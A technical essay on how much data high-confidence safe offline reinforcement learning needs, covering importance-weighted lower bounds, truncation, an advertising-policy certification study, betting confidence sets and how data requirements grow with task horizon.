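# How much data high-confidence safe batch reinforcement learning needs, and what is given up by methods that need less

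## Learning from recorded data and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision affects both an immediate reward and the situation in which the next decision is made. Usually a program learns by acting, observing the outcome and adjusting. In batch reinforcement learning, which most recent papers call offline reinforcement learning, the program receives a fixed set of records of decisions made under an earlier policy, or rule for choosing actions, and has to derive a better policy from those records alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes the goal as learning near-optimal policies from previously collected data. The approach is most appealing where experiments are too expensive or could hurt someone.

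A clinic might have years of records on patients treated for a recurring infection. At each visit, the doctor notes the patient's symptoms and test results, prescribes one of four drugs, and at the next visit records how the patient is doing. Someone now proposes a new rule for choosing the drug. No doctor has used the new rule, so any evidence for it has to come from patients treated under the old one.

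The symptoms and test results are the *state*, the prescription is the *action*, and a score for the patient's condition at the next visit is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctors' habits are a policy, even if unwritten. They are the *behaviour policy*, which produced the records, and in this example also the *baseline policy*, whose performance a new policy must not fall below. The proposed rule is the *candidate policy*. One patient's course of treatment is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the total of its rewards, sometimes with a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in a trajectory, or 1/(1-γ) with discounting. A policy's performance is its expected return, the average over all the patients it might be used to treat.

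The standard mathematical model for these problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is a strong assumption for the clinic, because a patient for whom two courses of a drug have already failed differs from one who has never taken it, so the state should include the treatment history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that defined safe batch algorithms in the sense used here, uses a more general model in which the policy sees only part of the state, because researchers often force real problems into the simpler model.

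### The condition, and how doing nothing satisfies it

Thomas also argues from a medical case, a disease that is sometimes fatal. A new treatment policy is safe to deploy, he proposes, if and only if the evidence guarantees with high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one. The user chooses a baseline level of performance and an allowed failure rate δ, and a safe algorithm must satisfy

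Pr(performance of the returned policy ≥ baseline) ≥ 1 − δ.

In *Lecture 14*, slides from a Stanford course, Brunskill (2020) takes the behaviour policy's performance as the usual baseline. Brunskill also requires that the guarantee not depend on how the algorithm's settings are tuned. Some methods allow an admissible loss ζ, so a new policy still counts as safe if it falls short of the baseline by no more than ζ.

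An algorithm may also return "no solution found" instead of a policy. The clinic then carries on as before, and the outcome counts as a success because no bad policy has reached a patient. As Thomas points out, this makes safety by itself trivial, since an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets the condition for every δ without any data. It is harder to meet the condition while often returning a good policy, and claims about how much data an algorithm needs refer to the data needed to do this.

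An algorithm needs much less data if it is allowed to return nothing. Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) has a stronger guarantee, that if the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm will with high probability change it for the better. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested the method with this guarantee on a small problem and found that a single policy change took more trajectories than the paper's plots could span, though it acknowledges that the method was never meant for such use. When its tests certify nothing, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) instead returns an uncertified selection, explicitly reports that it has no certificate, and leaves the user to decide whether to act on it.

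The probability in the condition ranges over the datasets that the behaviour policy might have produced, so it describes the procedure. Once the clinic has its one dataset and its one returned policy, that policy either beats the baseline or doesn't. The condition also doesn't guarantee that 95% of *returned* policies are good. If δ is 5% and the algorithm returns a policy for only one dataset in ten, half of the policies it returns could be worse than the baseline without breaking the guarantee. Thomas gives the extreme case of a baseline set above the performance of every possible policy, where any policy that a safe algorithm returns must be worse than the baseline.

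### "Safe" does not mean harmless

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. It can refer to the inherent randomness of outcomes, to care while exploring, or to uncertainty about the model from limited data. The safe-algorithm condition addresses the last of these, and it concerns a policy's average return.

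Suppose the old treatment gives every patient a return of 0.60, while the new one gives 95% of patients 0.70 and kills the other 5%, who get a return of zero. The new average is 0.665, so an algorithm that chooses this policy satisfies the condition. The reward function should have penalized death much more heavily, but then the protection comes from whoever wrote that function. Thomas acknowledges the problem and cites Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, whether or not they intended the result.

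In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) distinguish performance guarantees from safety guarantees. A performance guarantee concerns how well the new policy performs relative to the baseline, which is assumed to be safe. A safety guarantee limits the probability of reaching states that someone has marked as unsafe. From here on, "safe" refers to a performance guarantee unless otherwise stated.

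### What one percentage point costs

The simplest case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose the clinic has already treated n patients under the very policy it wants to judge. There is then no distribution shift, meaning no mismatch between the policy in the records and the policy under judgment. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that Brunskill uses, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ

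true performance ≥ sample mean − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Bringing the lower bound within 0.01 of the sample mean then requires about 15,000 trajectories. Halving the gap to 0.005 takes four times as many, about 60,000, because the gap shrinks with 1/√n. A gap of 0.1 needs only 150. Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data than narrowing the gap. At a gap of 0.01, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of trajectories from 15,000 to about 23,000.

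Whether a margin of 0.01 is small depends on how the total reward is scaled. Thomas's dissertation uses a toy gridworld problem in which an agent has at most 100 steps to cross a 4×4 grid. He deliberately set loose limits on the total reward, from −1,000 to 109. On that scale, 0.01 is 11 points, which is more than the 10 points the agent gets for reaching the goal, so fifteen thousand trajectories would not be enough to show whether a policy ever reaches it.

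### Finding, estimating and certifying

Finding a good policy, estimating its performance and certifying that it beats a baseline need different amounts of data. In a medical example, a return of 1 means a patient is cured and 0 means they are not. The old policy is known to cure 50% of patients, and the new one actually cures 60%.

With 50 patients on each policy, the clinic can often *find* the better policy, which shows the higher cure rate more than four times out of five. *Estimating* that policy's cure rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 patients on it. To *certify* it, the clinic needs Hoeffding's lower bound on its cure rate to exceed 0.5. With 150 patients, the bound is 0.1 below the sample mean, so the policy passes when the sample mean exceeds 0.6, which happens about half the time. A nine-in-ten chance of passing takes roughly 350 patients.

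So certifying a policy takes several times as much data as finding it, even when the data come from the candidate policy itself. In batch learning, the data come from a different policy, called the behaviour policy. Many methods correct for this with importance weights, which give a trajectory more weight if the candidate policy would have produced it more often than the behaviour policy did. These weights can be enormous. The largest possible weighted return then replaces the 1 in Hoeffding's formula, and the gap grows in proportion.

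Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their safe algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones to produce an improvement. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, their strictest version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but returned improvements with 900. Its output of "no solution found" at 50 trajectories was therefore not evidence that the existing policy was good.

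### Trajectories, transitions and visits

Papers measure data in different units. For methods that weight whole trajectories, the unit is the trajectory. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for comparing offline algorithms, defines its data as transitions, each a single step with its state, action, reward and next state. Galesloot and colleagues count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data, because the methods they build on copy the baseline wherever that count falls below a threshold.

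Converting between these units requires facts about the particular problem. Suppose the clinic has records of 1,000 patients with ten visits each, which is 1,000 trajectories or 10,000 transitions. With 50 states and four drugs there are 200 state-action pairs, so each pair appears 50 times on average. But if doctors prescribed the fourth drug at only 1% of visits, its 50 pairs have 100 transitions in total, an average of two each. A method that needs every pair to appear 50 times would need 25 times as many patients, and more still if some states are rare. Another clinic with 10,000 transitions might already have enough if its doctors prescribed the four drugs more evenly.

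Counting transitions also overstates the amount of evidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, and ten visits by one patient are not independent in the way that ten patients are. A bound on whole-trajectory returns uses each trajectory as one observation, so a million transitions could provide a thousand observations if the trajectories are long, or a hundred thousand if they are short.

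### What kind of guarantee

The Hoeffding bound gives a finite-sample guarantee. It holds for a dataset of any size, and the user can calculate every term in it. Thomas calls such methods exact. Their weakness is that they allow for the worst possible distribution of returns.

An approximate guarantee replaces the worst case with a statistical approximation. Student's t-test, for instance, assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which becomes more accurate as n grows. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, the t-test needs about 2,400 trajectories instead of 15,000 to bring the lower bound within 0.01 of the sample mean. However, the true failure rate is then only approximately δ and can exceed it. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one.

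Other theorems hold at every sample size, but their implications for a particular case can't be worked out from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a typical one: on the order of |S|H²C*/ε² samples suffice to come within ε of the best possible policy, where |S| is the number of states and H is the horizon. C*, the concentrability coefficient, measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the behaviour policy does. If the best policy prescribes the fourth drug about as rarely as the doctors did, C* may be close to 1. If it prescribes that drug to nearly everyone, C* is around 100 or more, and the data required grows by the same factor. The clinic can't tell which case it is in without already knowing the best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the exact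 coefficient is impossible to compute from data and that practitioners use substitutes. Results of this kind mostly accompany methods based on pessimism, which lower the estimated value of actions that the data support poorly. These results explain when offline learning can work, but they don't give a hospital board a guarantee it could use to approve a particular policy.

Even when a bound's constants can be computed, the bound may require too much data to be practical. For a gridworld similar to his own, Thomas estimates that one algorithm with a near-optimality guarantee would need about 10¹⁷ time steps, while his methods need about 10³ for a high-confidence improvement. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because guaranteeing near-optimality within a fixed number of steps is much harder than guaranteeing that the new policy will be no worse than the old one, or that the old one will be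 kept. But it does show how much the data requirement depends on the strength of the guarantee.

### What the methods take for granted

Almost all of these methods assume stationarity, meaning that the process that generated the records is the same one the new policy will face. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that have become resistant to a drug since the clinic collected its data. The old records then make the drug look better than it is, and choosing a higher confidence level does not correct for this. Wear in a robot's joints causes the same problem. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because conditions change. They also use this point to defend approximate guarantees, arguing that the error from treating a sample mean as normally distributed may be small compared with the error from treating a changing world as fixed. That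 argument seems fair for advertising, but weaker where the world is stable and the approximation is the main source of error.

The methods also need information about the old policy. Thomas and colleagues label every trajectory with the policy that generated it, because importance weights require the probability of each recorded action under that policy. Software that picks advertisements at random can log those probabilities, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each drug. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), which introduced the method that copies the baseline for rarely visited state-action pairs, assumes access to the baseline policy and argues that this is more natural than assuming its performance is known. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) lists the same requirement as a limitation of that approach. In the D4RL setting,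 the behaviour policy is unknown. Galesloot and colleagues mention that it can be estimated from the dataset, though the estimate introduces its own error.

The baseline may itself be an estimate. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to the initial policy's measured average performance, so the guarantee is relative to that measurement. If the measurement is too low, a policy can pass the test and still do worse than the one it replaces, and δ does not account for this error.

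## Certifying a new advertising policy before it is deployed

A busy website produces far more trajectories than a clinic, and its software can log the action probabilities that importance weights require. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such a website to test whether records from one policy can certify another that has never been run. The method takes a candidate policy from any source and computes a lower bound on its performance, which the company can compare with the old policy's.

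### Reweighting the old trajectories

Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and A cures 50% of those who take it while B cures 60%. A new rule that reversed the proportions would have a cure rate of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. We can calculate this rate from the old rule's records if we weight each patient by the new rule's probability of giving their drug divided by the old rule's. A patient on B gets the weight 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a patient on A gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The average of cures times weights over all the recorded patients is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 9 = 0.59.

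With several decisions in a row, the importance weight of a trajectory τ is the product of these ratios over all T decisions:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ candidate(aₜ|sₜ) / behaviour(aₜ|sₜ).

The importance-weighted return is w(τ) multiplied by the ordinary return R(τ). Its mean equals the candidate policy's performance for a simple reason. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the world supplies each next state and reward. The second group is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio, so w(τ) = Pr(τ | candidate) / Pr(τ | behaviour). Averaging over trajectories from the behaviour policy then gives

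Σ Pr(τ | behaviour) · R(τ) · w(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | candidate) · R(τ),

and the right-hand side is the candidate's expected return. Because of the cancellation, nobody needs a model of how patients or web users respond. The records can also come from several behaviour policies.

The equality requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If it never takes one of those actions, the sum on the left omits some trajectories. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing terms cannot be negative and the mean comes out too low. A lower bound on that mean is still a valid lower bound on the candidate's performance, but it is looser.

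### The long upper tail

An estimate that is right on average can still be nearly useless for a guarantee. The paper illustrates this with a simplified mountain car problem that has 20 decisions per trajectory. The behaviour policy is mediocre, and the candidate policy modifies it in the direction that improves performance. The authors generated 100,000 trajectories from the behaviour policy and computed the importance-weighted return of each.

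To find the largest value that could occur, they searched for the state and action at which the candidate's probability was highest relative to the behaviour policy's, and assumed that this pair came up at every step of a trajectory with a perfect return. The result was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The two policies need not differ greatly to produce a number this large. A ratio of about 3 per step is enough over 20 steps, since 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion, and the maximum grows exponentially with the horizon. The largest value in the actual data was about 316, and the mean was 0.191.

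The quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1, but the values used to estimate it are mostly small, occasionally in the hundreds, and conceivably in the billions. The one trajectory with a value of 316 adds 0.003 to the mean, as much as thousands of typical trajectories combined.

Thomas gives a more extreme case in his dissertation. For one pair of gridworld policies, the trajectory that matters most for judging the candidate has a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy. The candidate's true performance was about 0.97, but after four million trajectories none of the estimates he plotted had moved far towards it. Ordinary importance weighting is unbiased even here, but only when averaged over all possible datasets, including some too rare to be collected in practice. A typical dataset lacks the rare, enormous values and gives an estimate that is too low. Underestimating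 is safer than overestimating, but it means the method can reject an excellent policy almost indefinitely.

### Four lower bounds on the same data

For weighted returns, the gap in Hoeffding's inequality is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where b is the largest possible weighted return. With n = 100,000 trajectories and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is about 0.004. But b is in the billions, so the lower bound is −5,831,000 for a quantity known to be at least 0.

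The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the version by Maurer and Pontil (2009), also uses the sample variance V:

mean ≥ sample mean − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The range b is now divided by n instead of √n, which tightens the bound a great deal but still leaves it at −129,703. (Both printed figures imply a b of about 1.5 billion instead of 2.5 billion. The paper does not explain the difference, which does not affect the ranking.) Reducing the last term to 0.1 would take about 130 billion trajectories, while Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 10²⁰ for a gap of 0.1.

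Anderson's inequality, from 1969, uses the entire sorted sample. With high probability, the true cumulative distribution lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed one at every point. Here that distance is 0.0043, so in the worst case consistent with the data, a probability of 0.0043 that the sample places on its largest values belongs at zero. The bound is therefore equivalent to setting the 430 largest of the 100,000 values to zero and recomputing the mean, which falls from 0.191 to 0.055. Those 430 trajectories supply about 70% of the original mean. Anderson's inequality does not use b, but it requires identically distributed observations, so all the records must come from a single behaviour policy.

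The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived gives 0.154.

| Bound | What it uses | Effect of the largest possible value b | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Sample mean | Shrinks as b/√n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample mean and variance | Shrinks as b/n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Whole sorted sample | None | 0.055 |
| Truncated | Mean and variance after cutting the tail at c | None; c takes its place | 0.154 |

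### How truncation works

The derivation replaces every importance-weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a chosen cut-off. If c is 100, a value of 316 becomes 100 and a value of 0.5 stays the same. This replacement cannot raise the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance.

Y lies between 0 and c by construction, however large X might have been. Dividing by c gives a variable between 0 and 1, to which the empirical Bernstein inequality applies. Multiplying back by c yields the same formula as before, with Y in place of X and c in place of b:

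performance ≥ sample mean of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance of Y. For the mountain car data, the best cut-off is around 100, and the last term falls from about 130,000 to about 0.009. The remaining distance between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the part of the mean that truncation removes and from the spread of the values that are left.

Raising c increases the last term, and at c = b the formula becomes the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound. But if c is too low, truncation removes most of the mean. The best value depends on the data, but the proof requires c to be fixed in advance. If an analyst tried many cut-offs on the same trajectories and reported the best result, that result would partly reflect luck, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

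Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data at random. They use one twentieth of the trajectories to predict the bound that each possible c would give on the rest, then compute the bound once on the rest, using the c with the best prediction. This preserves the guarantee but leaves 5% of the data out of the bound. In his dissertation, Thomas calls the result the collapsed upper tail inequality. There he sets aside a fifth of the data instead and admits that the scheme for choosing c is ad hoc.

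A comparison in the dissertation suggests that this care requires little extra data. In 2013, Bottou and colleagues independently proposed a similar method that sets the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the dataset and zeroes the weights above it. Because this threshold depends on the same data as the bound, their guarantee is only approximate. Thomas found his own bound tighter in every gridworld comparison, so accepting the weaker guarantee did not reduce the amount of data needed there.

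### The advertising study

The data for the main experiment came from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The company used advertising software from Adobe, which all three authors list as an affiliation. They fitted a simulator to the company's records and used trajectories generated from it, rather than the records themselves, so they could check the bounds against a policy's true performance.

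In the simulator, 31 numbers describe a user. The policy chooses between two classes of advertisement, the user clicks (reward 1) or does not (reward 0), and the description updates. A trajectory has 20 such decisions, and rewards are not discounted. Over a million trajectories each, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one averaged 0.086. Users therefore clicked on 0.38% of advertisements under the old policy and 0.43% under the new, a relative improvement of about 12%.

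With two million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound certified at 95% confidence that the new policy would achieve at least 0.077, just above the old policy's 0.0765. The authors say that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. They generated three million more trajectories, for a total of five million, and the bound rose to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound on all six million. The paper prints the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the policy's true value. Hoeffding's inequality never produced a bound above −22 in this experiment.

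The bound from two million trajectories exceeds the old policy's performance by only 0.0005, while the standard deviation of the bounds across ten repetitions reached 0.002 at some point in the experiment. A different two million trajectories might well have failed to certify the same policy.

Collecting two million full trajectories could take far longer than the week or so suggested by the authors' comparison with the site's several hundred thousand visitors a day. A trajectory is one user's history over 20 decisions, so two million of them contain 40 million advertising decisions, and most visitors don't come back 20 times. In a later study for a different company, Thomas cut trajectories to 10 decisions because few visitors returned more than ten times.

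The paper also reverses the calculation by plotting the confidence in every possible lower bound. A manager can read off how confident the company can be, given the data, that the new policy is no more than, say, 5% worse than the old one. Each point on the plot holds at its own confidence level, but Thomas warns that they do not all hold simultaneously.

### Why a small gain in rare clicks costs so much

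Part of the data requirement would remain even if the company ran the new policy directly and needed no importance weights. More than nine trajectories in ten contain no click. If clicks are roughly independent, the number of clicks per trajectory has a mean of 0.086 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is some 30 times the improvement of 0.0095 that the company wants to detect.

Since a trajectory could in principle contain 20 clicks, Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts for the range but not the variance, would need about 6.6 million trajectories to bring its lower bound within 0.0095 of the sample mean. The empirical Bernstein inequality would need only about 33,000, because it also uses the variance, which is tiny compared with the range when clicks are rare.

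The two million trajectories in the study are about 60 times as many as those 33,000. Judging the new policy from the old policy's records multiplies the data needed by roughly that factor.

Showing that the new policy is better takes much less data than showing how much better it is. Increasing the data from two to five million trajectories narrowed the gap between the reported bound and the true value from 0.009 to 0.0057, almost exactly the factor of √2.5 that the 1/√n rule predicts. If the rule continues to hold, certifying half of the true improvement would take about 7 million trajectories, and certifying nine tenths of it would take about 180 million.

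The last million of the six million trajectories came from the new policy, so their importance weights are all 1, with no long tail. By the same arithmetic as above, they should support a lower bound of about 0.085 on their own, but pooling them with the five million noisy old ones gave only 0.081. The general form of the theorem allows a separate cut-off for each trajectory and gives more weight to those with low cut-offs. Using it would have let the new data count for more, but the authors used a single cut-off for simplicity.

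In his dissertation, Thomas reports a certificate that needed much less data, using a simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 20 company. With 100,000 trajectories of 10 decisions each, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.00447 per visit, above the old policy's rate of 0.00432. The new policy's true rate was about 0.00496. A tenth of the data came from a policy that chose at random between the two classes of advertisement. Companies often run such a policy on a few users to collect data for later analysis.

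This study differed from the first in several ways. The trajectories were half as long, and the relative improvement was slightly larger, at nearly 15%. The estimator was also better, because it weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot affect it. The new policy was probably also closer to the ones that produced the data, since the bound was only a little further below the true value than it would have been with trajectories from the new policy itself. Without experiments that vary these factors separately, we can't tell which accounts for most of the twentyfold saving in data.

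### Tighter bounds since 2015

The 2015 bounds are somewhat more conservative than they need to be. Thomas tested them on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, as importance-weighted returns do. In a million trials, neither the Anderson bound nor the truncated bound ever exceeded the true mean, although a 95% bound may do so in up to 5% of cases. A method with a failure rate closer to the allowed 5% could certify more from the same data.

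Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, gave the first proven improvement on Anderson's bound that holds for every sample. To compute an upper bound, their method simulates the percentiles of the unknown distribution at which the sorted observations might lie. For each simulated draw, it finds the highest mean compatible with a sample that scores no higher than the observed one on a chosen scale. The bound is the 95th percentile of those means. A lower bound follows by symmetry. One version of the method is never looser than Anderson's bound for any sample, and Anderson's is never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels.

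Phan and colleagues mention importance-weighted returns as a motivation for their bound, but these returns are close to the worst case for it. The bound improves on Anderson's by using both ends of the range, so the two coincide when only one end is known or the other is too far away to matter. For a lower bound on importance-weighted returns, the lower end is 0 and the upper end may be in the billions. In the simulations, too, the gain over Anderson's bound was large for some distributions but nearly disappeared for the one whose mirror image has a long upper tail. Phan and colleagues also designed the method for small samples, and the computation takes a few seconds with 50 observations. They did not measure how much data it saves on importance-weighted returns, and for data like the mountain car trajectories it may save almost none.

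The approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) looks more promising. It tests each possible value m of the mean with a betting game that is fair if m is the true mean. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation X, stakes some of it on X being above m. The size of the bet, λ, can depend on all earlier observations. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(X − m). If the true mean is m, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At 95% confidence, a gambler who turns one unit into 20 has therefore ruled out m. The lower bound is the smallest m that has not been ruled out.

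*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals correspond to particular betting strategies. A strategy that adapts to the variance and skew of the data can give tighter bounds, and in their own comparisons Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found betting intervals clearly narrower than the older ones.

The saving is easiest to calculate for their simplest variant, an empirical Bernstein interval. For large samples, its half-width approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation. Maurer and Pontil's interval has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). At 95% confidence, the newer interval therefore needs about 16% fewer observations for the same width, or about 19% fewer if only a lower bound is needed. If the 19% saving carried over to truncated returns, the two million advertising trajectories would fall to about 1.6 million.

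Waudby-Smith and Ramdas state their results for values between 0 and 1, and a user could apply them unchanged to truncated returns. A lower bound alone doesn't require a maximum for X, because the gambler bets only upwards. As long as X cannot be negative and λ is at most 1/m, the wealth never falls below zero, however large X is. The user therefore doesn't need to set data aside to choose a cut-off.

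Betting bounds also solve a problem that the advertising study does not address. The study computed a bound from two million trajectories, then collected more data because that bound was judged too weak, and computed another. Each bound holds with 95% confidence by itself, but the chance that at least one of several is wrong can exceed 5%. Dividing δ equally among three looks would restore the joint guarantee but require about 30% more data. A betting bound can remain valid at every sample size at once, so a company can check it daily and stop when it is satisfied, though the bound is somewhat wider than one computed for a single sample size.

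Sharper inequalities could reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of about 2.7, from two million trajectories to roughly 700,000. In large samples, the main term of the truncated bound is about 2.7 standard errors at 95% confidence. No valid bound can do better than about 1.6 standard errors, the figure for a normal distribution and the one that t-tests and bootstrap methods aim for. Importance weighting had raised the data requirement by a factor of about 60, so most of that increase would remain unless the weights became less variable.

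## How the data needed grows with the length of the task

The variability of the importance weights depends on how many decisions a trajectory contains and how far the candidate policy departs from the behaviour policy at each one. We can calculate both effects exactly in a small constructed task with 20 decisions, each between two actions, A and B. The behaviour policy chooses at random with equal probability. The candidate policy always chooses A, and choosing A 20 times in a row earns a return of 1.

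The behaviour policy produces 20 A's about once in a million trajectories (once in 2²⁰). That trajectory gets a weight of 2²⁰, because each of its 20 actions is twice as likely under the candidate. Every other trajectory contains a B, which the candidate never chooses, so its weight is zero. The weighted return still averages 1, but its variance is 2²⁰ − 1. With n trajectories the standard error is √((2²⁰ − 1)/n), so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 105 million trajectories, of which around 100 match the candidate.

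### Distance matters as much as length

If the candidate chooses A with probability 0.6, the ratio at each decision is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the mean squared ratio is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. Over 20 decisions, the mean squared weight is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the general rule that if the ratios at different steps are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight is the mean squared ratio at one step raised to the power of the horizon. For a candidate that chooses A with probability 0.9, the mean squared ratio at one step is 1.64, and the mean squared weight over 20 decisions is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000.

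The table assumes that every trajectory has a return of 1, so the variance is the mean squared weight minus 1.

| Candidate's probability of A | Mean squared weight, one decision | Mean squared weight, 20 decisions | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.1, 20 decisions | The same, 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 120 | 380 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 20,000 | 2 million | 39 billion |
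| 1 | 2 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 110 trillion |

All three rows grow exponentially, but at very different rates. The mean squared weight doubles about every 18 decisions for the first candidate and every 1.4 decisions for the second. If the candidate chooses A with probability 0.5 + d, the mean squared weight for one decision is 1 + 4d², so the data needed stays roughly constant as the horizon H grows only if d shrinks in proportion to 1/√H. A candidate that chooses A with probability 0.51 over 2,000 decisions takes about as much data to judge as one that chooses it with probability 0.6 over 20. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the largest possible ratio C at a single step. Its bound on the data contains the factor C^H, which stays constant only if C is within about 1/H of 1.

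The user may not notice from the data that the variance grows with the length of the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which the variance rises from 2.8 at 4 decisions to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. In estimates from 100,000 simulated trajectories, the variance was lower at 64 decisions than at 32, because the trajectories that account for most of it were too rare to appear.

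### Long tasks can be easy or hard

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the data needed by two common estimators can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their example, action A moves the agent along a chain of states, and choosing B even once moves it permanently to a second chain without rewards. The only reward, of 1, comes from choosing A in the last state of the first chain. If the behaviour policy chooses at random and the candidate always chooses A, the estimate from n trajectories of H decisions has variance (2^H − 1)/n. This generalizes the 20-decision case to any length.

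Their other theorem concerns weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. In the chain problem, the estimate is 0 until the data include an all-A trajectory, and exactly 1 afterwards. With 20 decisions, it takes about 3.1 million trajectories to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is about a thirtieth of 105 million, but the number still doubles with every added decision. The theorems show that this growth can happen with these estimators, but not that it happens in every long task.

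Jiang and Xie describe a task where the data needed shouldn't grow exponentially with the task's length. It has a single state and two actions, A and B. Suppose that each A independently earns either 0 or 1/20, with a fixed but unknown probability. Three random trajectories of 20 decisions contain about 30 A's, which is enough to estimate the always-A policy's return with a standard error below 0.1. The exponential growth comes from the estimator, because importance sampling on whole trajectories uses only those with 20 A's in a row. In the chain problem, a better estimator wouldn't help much, because the behaviour policy reaches the last rewarding state only once in 2¹⁹ trajectories, so the data itself lacks the needed information.

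### Lower bounds that hold for any method

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive lower bounds on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The first bound assumes almost no structure. Observations and actions are discrete, rewards come only at the end, and the state is the entire history, so two trajectories that diverge never reach the same state again. The bound is the sum over steps of the squared cumulative weight times the variance that the environment introduces at that step.

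Suppose 20 A's earn 0 or 1 with equal probability instead of always earning 1. The variance bound for one trajectory is then 2²⁰/4, so a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 26 million trajectories. Running the candidate policy itself would take 25. The bound does not cover biased estimators such as weighted importance sampling. It is also uninformative when the outcome of 20 A's is certain, because it is then zero.

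A second bound uses the Markov assumption, which saves data only to the extent that different histories lead to the same state. It assumes finitely many states, each of which can occur at only one time step. It replaces the cumulative weight with a ratio of visitation frequencies, which is how often the candidate reaches a state and takes a given action there, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. If all histories lead to the same final state, and only the last action affects the coin flip, this ratio is 2 and the bound falls from 26 million trajectories to 50. In the chain problem, only one path leads to the final reward, so the ratio is still 2²⁰ and the bound stays at 26 million.

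Learning a good policy has a lower bound of its own. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider an algorithm that must return a policy within ε of the best one, with probability 1 − δ, on every problem with S states, A actions and H decisions. It needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ)/ε²

trajectories. They assume that a fixed policy collects the data, and that someone chose this policy before knowing anything about the problem. The bound holds even for the best such choice, which is to act uniformly at random. For the clinic with 50 states, four drugs and ten visits, the first factor is 4¹⁰, which happens to equal 2²⁰. With only five states it would be 4⁴ = 256, however long the treatment. A simple method that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them comes close to this bound, so the exponent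 is about right for the worst case. If analysts could sample any state-action pair at will, the requirement would no longer be exponential.
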